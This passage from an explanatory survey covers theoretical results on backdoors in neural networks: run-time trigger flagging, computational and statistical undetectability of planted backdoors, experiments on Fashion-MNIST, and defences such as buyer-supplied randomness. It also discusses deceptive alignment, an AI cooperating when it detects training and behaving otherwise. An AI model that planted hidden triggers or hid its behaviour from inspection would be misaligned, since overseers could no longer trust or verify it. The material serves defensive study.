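The hardness assumption also seems slightly too broad. When k is about √n, as in the experiments, the assumption covers strengths up to nearly √(n log n/N). For very large n, part of this range lies above √(n/N), the threshold above which ordinary PCA works as an efficient test.

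### Flagging a trigger at run time

A defender may not have to judge the network in advance. In *Backdoor Defense, Learnability and Obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues analyse a defender who has to decide whether a particular input is the trigger. In their game, which formalises the one ARC describes, the defender receives either the original function with a random input or the backdoored function with the trigger. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs, and the trigger is drawn from it at random. The two functions must disagree on the trigger but can disagree on at most a fraction ε of all inputs.

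The attacker has to commit to the original function before the trigger is drawn. Suppose the trigger were drawn first, and every available function answered 1 on a single input and 0 on all the others. The attacker could then choose an original function that answers 1 on the trigger and a backdoored function that answers 1 on some other input. Whichever function the defender was given, it would almost always come with an unrelated input on which it answers 0. The defender therefore couldn't tell the two functions apart better than chance.

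If the defender has unlimited computing power, the outcome depends on ε, the fraction of inputs on which the clean and backdoored functions disagree, and on the variety of functions available. The usual measure of variety is the VC dimension d, the largest number of inputs on which the functions can produce every possible pattern of answers. Christiano and colleagues prove that the best defender wins with probability at least 1 − 15dε. If d is 1,000 and ε is one in a million, the defender wins at least 98.5% of the time.

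The defender can win by training a new function on a limited sample of the suspect function's outputs, repeating this with fresh samples, and taking a majority vote of the new functions on the given input. If the vote differs from the suspect function's output, the defender flags the input. The samples are small enough that most contain no input on which the original and backdoored functions differ, so the new functions tend to match the original. A backdoor that affects fewer inputs is therefore easier to catch this way, though harder to find by ordinary testing.

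ARC says a neural network's VC dimension is similar to its number of parameters. The 15dε bound would therefore be useful for a network with a billion parameters only if the disagreement rate were far below one in a billion.

The general strategy takes exponential time, but a fast version exists for any class of functions that an efficient algorithm can learn from random examples. Christiano and colleagues use an idealised source of random answers to construct a class that a defender can protect efficiently even though no efficient algorithm can learn it, so efficient defence does not require efficient learning.

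Decision trees show how a defender can use a function's internal structure. A tree checks one bit of the input at a time until it reaches an answer, called a leaf. If inputs are uniformly random, only about one in a million reaches any particular leaf 20 checks deep. A backdoor that affects very few inputs must involve a deep leaf, so the defender can flag any input that ends at one. This takes about as long as running the tree once and requires no learning.

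Christiano and colleagues prove that no efficient run-time defence works for the class of all polynomial-size Boolean circuits, which ARC describes as essentially as expressive as neural networks. The proof assumes that one-way functions exist and that programs can be efficiently obfuscated, meaning scrambled so that no efficient test can tell apart two programs with the same behaviour. The result holds even when the original and backdoored circuits disagree on only one input and the defender is given that input.

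Still, a backdoor that is undetectable in the weights may be easy to counter at run time. Goldwasser and colleagues describe a defence that averages a network's answers over many slightly altered copies of each input. If the right answers vary smoothly with the input and the trigger is a small enough change, the averaging cancels the trigger's effect. The defender doesn't need to know whether the network has a backdoor, but does need an upper bound on the size of the trigger. A buyer can't use this defence or run-time flagging to find out before running the network whether someone has tampered with it.

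### How far do the proofs apply to ordinary training?

The theorems show only that some backdoors are undetectable. They are consistent with the successful weight-only detection on the clothing classifiers, whose backdoors came from poisoned training data. Goldwasser and colleagues expect that data poisoning would probably not produce undetectable backdoors, because existing defences can find the traces it leaves. Their results require an attacker who controls the training process, such as a company that trains a network for a client. Someone who only adds bad examples to a public dataset has much less control over training.

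Ordinary training also differs from the training in the proofs. In the cosine and ReLU networks, the clean hidden-layer weights follow a known bell curve, so the proofs can compare backdoored weights with an exact distribution. Training by gradient descent usually adjusts every layer, and nobody has a formula for the resulting distribution. Goldwasser and colleagues call their result a proof of concept and leave open whether their weight-level backdoors could survive further training.

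Bogdanov and colleagues raise a different objection to the cosine result. A backdoor is most useful to an attacker if nobody else can make the network fail so easily. In these networks, someone who knows nothing about the backdoor can efficiently find input changes that work even better than the attacker's, so the backdoor, though undetectable, gives the attacker little advantage over an outsider.

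Christiano and colleagues are also interested in ordinary training because they use backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment, the possibility that an AI system learns to cooperate when it sees signs that it is in training and to behave differently otherwise. The conditions for bad behaviour would then emerge from training itself rather than from an attacker's random choice of trigger, so relearning the function from its own answers might reproduce the problem.

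ARC thinks ordinary training is unlikely to produce anything as precise as the obfuscated circuits in the impossibility proof. But it points out that most trained networks are already largely incomprehensible to the people who study them, and this could hide a backdoor without deliberate scrambling. In the proof, a defender who had the attacker's secret key could easily detect the trigger. ARC suggests that observing the whole training process might give a defender a similar advantage.

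Buyers could also ask a supplier to prove that it trained the network honestly. Goldwasser and colleagues note that such a proof would have to cover the random numbers used in training as well as the data and the algorithm. Producing it would currently take much more computation than the training. The proof would also be of limited use to a buyer who relies on the supplier's expertise to choose the training method, because the buyer would have no independent standard of honest training to check against.

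## Can backdoored and clean weights be statistically almost identical?

The proofs in the previous section rule out only efficient tests, so an examiner with unlimited computing power might still find those backdoors. In July 2026, Bogdanov and colleagues proved that, for one class of deep networks, honest and backdoored training produce almost the same probability distribution over weights, so even an examiner with unlimited computing power could not reliably tell the two apart from the weights.

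Each network in this class begins with a layer that compresses n inputs to m outputs, using random weights that training never changes. The total variation distance between clean and backdoored networks is at most √(m/n), ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. With a million inputs and 100 outputs, √(m/n) is 0.01. If the distance were exactly 0.01, the best possible examiner would correctly identify a network as clean or backdoored 50.5% of the time, although the ignored factors could make the real figure somewhat higher.

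This limit applies to every detector, because the guessing game's cap of (1 + d)/2 holds for any method the examiner uses. The limit also doesn't depend on any mathematical problem being hard.

The dishonest trainer changes only how the first layer's random numbers are generated. The rest of the training is the same, on the same data. Applying one procedure to two nearly identical distributions can't make them easier to tell apart, so the limit covers all the layers. Measuring accuracy is another such procedure, so average clean accuracy can't differ by more than the total variation distance. The same bound applies to accuracy on a single class or on blurred pictures.

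### A simple test that almost reaches the limit

Bogdanov and colleagues also show that the bound is nearly exact. For a first layer with n inputs and m outputs, an examiner can add up the squares of all the weights. The total averages mn in clean networks and about mn − m in backdoored ones, with a standard deviation of about √(2mn). The two averages are therefore about √(m/(2n)) standard deviations apart. With a million inputs and 100 outputs, the gap is 0.007 standard deviations, which gives an AUC of 0.502.

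As the networks grow, this small advantage shrinks too slowly for the backdoor to meet the strict definition of white-box undetectability. If one trainer supplies k networks, all clean or all backdoored, the examiner can also increase the advantage by averaging their totals, which multiplies the separation by √k. A separation of three standard deviations would take about 180,000 networks of this size.

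### Which networks does the theorem cover?

The theorem requires the network's first layer to be a frozen matrix of independent, normally distributed random numbers, with far fewer outputs than inputs. Most image classifiers and language models train their first layer, so it doesn't cover them. Some real methods use frozen random layers, because a random compression roughly preserves the distances between inputs and leaves fewer weights to train. Bogdanov and colleagues suspect that their result extends to other random compressing matrices, but they haven't proved it.

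The later layers must neither stretch nor shrink distances too much. If g is the function they compute, there must be positive numbers α and β such that, for any two inputs u and v to these layers,

α|u − v| ≤ |g(u) − g(v)| ≤ β|u − v|.

Ordinary ReLU fails this condition because it turns both −1 and −2 into 0. Leaky ReLU meets it because it multiplies negative numbers by a small constant, such as 0.01, instead of replacing them with 0. A later layer with fewer outputs than inputs also fails, since it gives some different inputs the same output. This excludes most classifiers, which end in a narrow layer with one output per class. Embedding models, which turn each input into a long list of numbers so that similar inputs get similar lists, can qualify.

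Finally, the inputs must be whole numbers in a limited range, such as pixel brightnesses from 0 to 255. A matrix with more inputs than outputs always has directions along which the input can change without affecting the output. If inputs could take any value, anyone could find these directions with elementary algebra, so the secret would give no advantage. Finding such a change is hard only when the inputs are restricted in this way.

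Only the first condition affects how close the backdoored weights are to clean ones. The other two ensure that the holder of the secret can do something outsiders can't. If someone put an ordinary classifier on top of a backdoored first layer, the weights would therefore be just as hard to tell from clean ones, but the proof that outsiders can't match the holder would no longer apply.

### What the secret does

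The secret is a pattern z of +1s and −1s, one for each input number. Adding z to any input x changes every entry by one step but barely changes the network's output. For a picture of 784 pixels, x and x + z are a distance of 28 apart, and an ordinary change of that length would change the output noticeably.

Suppose an archive compares the embeddings of the old and new versions of a photograph to check whether anyone has altered it. Someone who knows the pattern could add it to the photograph, and the two embeddings would be almost the same. They could add a multiple of the pattern to make the change more visible.

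This gives the holder much less control than a trigger like the yellow square in *BadNets*, because the holder can't choose the network's answer. The output barely changes when it should change, so attack success rate has no direct equivalent here.

Bogdanov and colleagues instead measure the backdoor's strength. They take the smallest difference in outputs that an efficient outsider can achieve with any two distinct inputs, and divide it by the largest difference between the outputs of the holder's pairs. A strength above 1 means that the holder can do something that no efficient outsider can. The theorem gives a strength of at least about

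2^(n/m) / √(nm),

divided by the distortion β/α of the later layers. With 10,000 inputs and 100 first-layer outputs, this is about 10^27 before distortion. Each leaky ReLU with a constant of 0.01 can reduce it by a factor of 100, so five of them would still leave about 10^17.

The new theorem needs a hardness assumption only for its claim that outsiders cannot find such pairs, not for its claim that the weights look honest. Bogdanov and colleagues assume the hardness of learning with errors, a standard cryptographic problem. They build on *Adaptive Robustness of Hypergrid Johnson-Lindenstrauss* (2025), by the same three researchers and Vinod Vaikuntanathan, which found that such pairs are hard to find for a single random layer. That paper includes a reduction from continuous learning with errors, the problem that hides the backdoor in the cosine networks.

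### The experiments

Bogdanov and colleagues trained an embedding model on Fashion-MNIST, a set of 70,000 small greyscale pictures of clothing, to show that a network can satisfy the conditions and still be useful. The frozen first layer compressed each picture from 784 pixels to 256 numbers, and a training penalty limited how much the later layers distorted distances. A linear classifier on the embeddings was about 89% accurate on test pictures, compared with at most 84% for purely linear models. Adding the pattern could push pixels beyond pure black or white, so the researchers made the pictures greyer, which lowered accuracy to about 86.5%.

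In their illustration, they added the pattern to a picture of an ankle boot. The altered picture's embedding was much closer to the original's than another ankle boot's was. They say the distance between the original and altered pictures' embeddings can be orders of magnitude smaller than between those of other pictures in the same class, depending on how much statistical undetectability the trainer gives up.

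This experiment does not test undetectability, because the researchers report one accuracy for the model and do not compare honest and backdoored versions. They also leave the total variation distance at such sizes to future work. The distance is probably not negligible. For a 784-to-256 layer, the sum-of-squares test separates honest and backdoored versions by about 0.40 standard deviations (an AUC of 0.61), and about 55 networks from one trainer would give a separation of three standard deviations. The theorem's formula for strength, again ignoring constants, gives only about 0.02 at this size, so it does not guarantee the holder any advantage.

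A separate experiment used three search algorithms to test how hard it is to find an extremely strong pattern planted in a single layer with 100 inputs. The table shows how far each change to the input moved the layer's output.

| First-layer outputs | Planted pattern | Best result of the three algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.03 |
| 20 | 2.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.09 |
| 30 | 3.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.13 |

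The planted patterns did at least 190 million times better, but Bogdanov and colleagues acknowledge that the patterns were far too strong for the theorem's statistical guarantee to apply. By a rough count, fewer than one clean layer in 10^50 would contain such a strong pattern by chance, even with 10 outputs. An examiner with unlimited computing power who searched for and found one could be almost certain that somebody had planted it.

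Bogdanov and colleagues think it plausible that no efficient test detects these stronger backdoors, but they haven't proved it. A standard test for a bell curve found nothing unusual in the weights of one backdoored layer. That is weak evidence, since an examiner could run many other tests. A fourth algorithm, LLL, which looks for short vectors in lattices, is guaranteed to find the planted pattern if the pattern is strong enough. In trials with up to 50 inputs, LLL failed only when the pattern was below a certain strength.

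### Honest networks have the same weakness

Backdoored weights can look clean because clean networks contain such patterns too. A layer with 100 inputs has 2^100, or about 10^30, possible patterns of +1s and −1s. If it has ten outputs, the chance that a given pattern moves all ten by less than 1/500 of the usual amount is about 10^−28. A clean layer of this size therefore contains about 140 such patterns by chance, on average. Finding one by trying patterns at random would take about 10^28 attempts.

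Backdoored training slightly favours first layers with many of these patterns. A layer's probability under backdoored training is its probability under honest training, multiplied by the number of sufficiently strong patterns it contains and divided by the average number. Suppose there were three possible layers, with 9, 10 and 11 patterns, and honest training produced each a third of the time. Backdoored training would produce them with probabilities 9/30, 10/30 and 11/30. The total variation distance between the two distributions would be 1/30, so the best examiner would be right 51.7% of the time.

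The best possible test is therefore to count the patterns and answer "backdoored" if there are more than average. An unlimited examiner could run this test but would learn little from it, because the count varies little from layer to layer when m is much smaller than n. Merely finding a pattern is even less informative, since nearly every honest network contains one.

An honest trainer could produce exactly the same weights as a dishonest one. The two networks would then give the same output on every input, including x + z. This undermines the argument from representation in a way that the computational results do not, because the argument needs an input on which the backdoored and clean networks give different outputs. The weakness is in the weights, as the argument requires, but it doesn't distinguish the networks because both have it.

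The difference is that the dishonest trainer has a copy of z, perhaps on another computer, while the honest trainer doesn't know any such pattern and can't efficiently find one. An examiner needs evidence from outside the weights to tell which trainer made the network.

The toy road-sign classifier had a unit that responded to the trigger, but neither these networks nor the cosine networks need one. Collins and colleagues stress that no step in their implementation of the cosine networks checks for the trigger, so an examiner has no such check to find.

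By the same reasoning, no statistically undetectable backdoor can be a distinctive feature of the weights. If the total variation distance between the clean and backdoored weight distributions is 0.01, at least 99% of clean networks must have any property that all backdoored ones have, even if nobody could compute the property in practice.

A buyer can still prevent this attack by controlling the random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the buyer could supply them, or that several servers could generate them jointly, which is safe if at least one server is honest. For the networks in this theorem, protecting the first layer this way would be enough. A trainer who received a random first layer from the buyer would have to search for a pattern like any outsider.

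### Is it really a backdoor?

Arguably, a network identical to an honest one has no backdoor in the usual sense. NIST, the American standards agency, defines a *trojan* as a malicious modification that can alter a system's intended function when an attacker gives a signal. Here, the dishonest trainer has tampered with the random numbers, but the finished weights may be exactly what an honest trainer would have produced. The secret pattern also doesn't switch on a new behaviour, because the network responds to it in the same way whoever trained it.

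But deliberate tampering gives the holder a power that other people lack. Goldwasser and colleagues similarly distinguish backdoors from natural adversarial examples, which are small input changes that fool a network. Anyone can potentially exploit a natural adversarial example, but using a backdoor requires a secret key. By that standard, the pattern is a backdoor. It also differs from natural trojans, which outsiders can find and exploit.

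As with natural trojans, the answer depends partly on whether "backdoored" describes a network or its history. Choudhary and colleagues mix the two when they define a clean classifier as one that does its intended task and doesn't respond to a trigger "planted" by an attacker. The word "planted" refers to the network's history, but they also call the definition purely behavioural, which means any classifier that gives the same answers as a clean one must also be clean. If an honest and a dishonest trainer produced the same network, the definition would contradict itself, because the two copies would behave identically despite their different histories.

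How a network was trained matters to a buyer even when its weights are the same as a clean network's, because a dishonest supplier knows a secret that lets it control the network.

Bogdanov and colleagues point out that the secret also has a legitimate use as proof of who trained a model. The trainer reveals z, and anyone can check that the network gives nearly equal outputs on z and on an input of all zeros. An efficient forger has only a negligible probability of producing a pattern that passes, and the secret has almost no effect on the network's performance.

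Revealing z also lets everyone else use it, so this simple proof works only once. The researchers suggest zero-knowledge proofs, which let people show that they know a secret without disclosing it. The proof identifies only whoever generated the first layer. If another company kept that layer and trained new layers after it that met the conditions, the original trainer could still pass the check.

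### Comparison with the computational results

The table compares this theorem with the earlier guarantees for examiners who see all the weights.

| Result | Who can't detect the backdoor | Assumption needed for undetectability | Networks | Is the planted behaviour absent from clean networks? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, cosine units | Efficient examiners | Lattice problems are hard | One hidden layer with random, untrained weights | Only partly: other input changes that anyone can find work even better |
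| Goldwasser and colleagues, ReLU units | Efficient examiners | Planted cliques are hard to detect | One hidden layer with random, untrained weights | Yes: clean weights have no hidden direction of extra variance |
| Choudhary and colleagues | Efficient examiners | Sparse PCA detection is hard | Trained image classifiers, compared with noisy copies | Yes, by their definition of a clean network |
| Bogdanov and colleagues | All examiners, apart from an advantage of about √(m/n) | None | Deep networks with a frozen random first layer | No: clean networks have such pairs too |

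In the ReLU networks and the trained image classifiers, the backdoored weights contain something that clean weights lack, and it stays hidden only because finding it takes too much computation. An efficient algorithm for sparse PCA detection would expose both backdoors. An efficient algorithm for lattice problems wouldn't make the backdoored and clean networks in Bogdanov and colleagues' theorem any easier to tell apart. It might let outsiders find the pairs that only the trainer can find now, but they still wouldn't learn whether the network was backdoored.

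No one knows whether ordinary classifiers can have a statistically undetectable backdoor that forces a chosen answer. For such a backdoor to exist, nearly all clean classifiers would already need to have a similar weakness. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* provides some evidence that they do. It identifies directions in the activations of trained image classifiers that an attacker can exploit, and argues that such channels "need not be planted, only identified". But the attack also changes the output layer's weights to strengthen the chosen direction, and the paper only conjectures that this change is undetectable.
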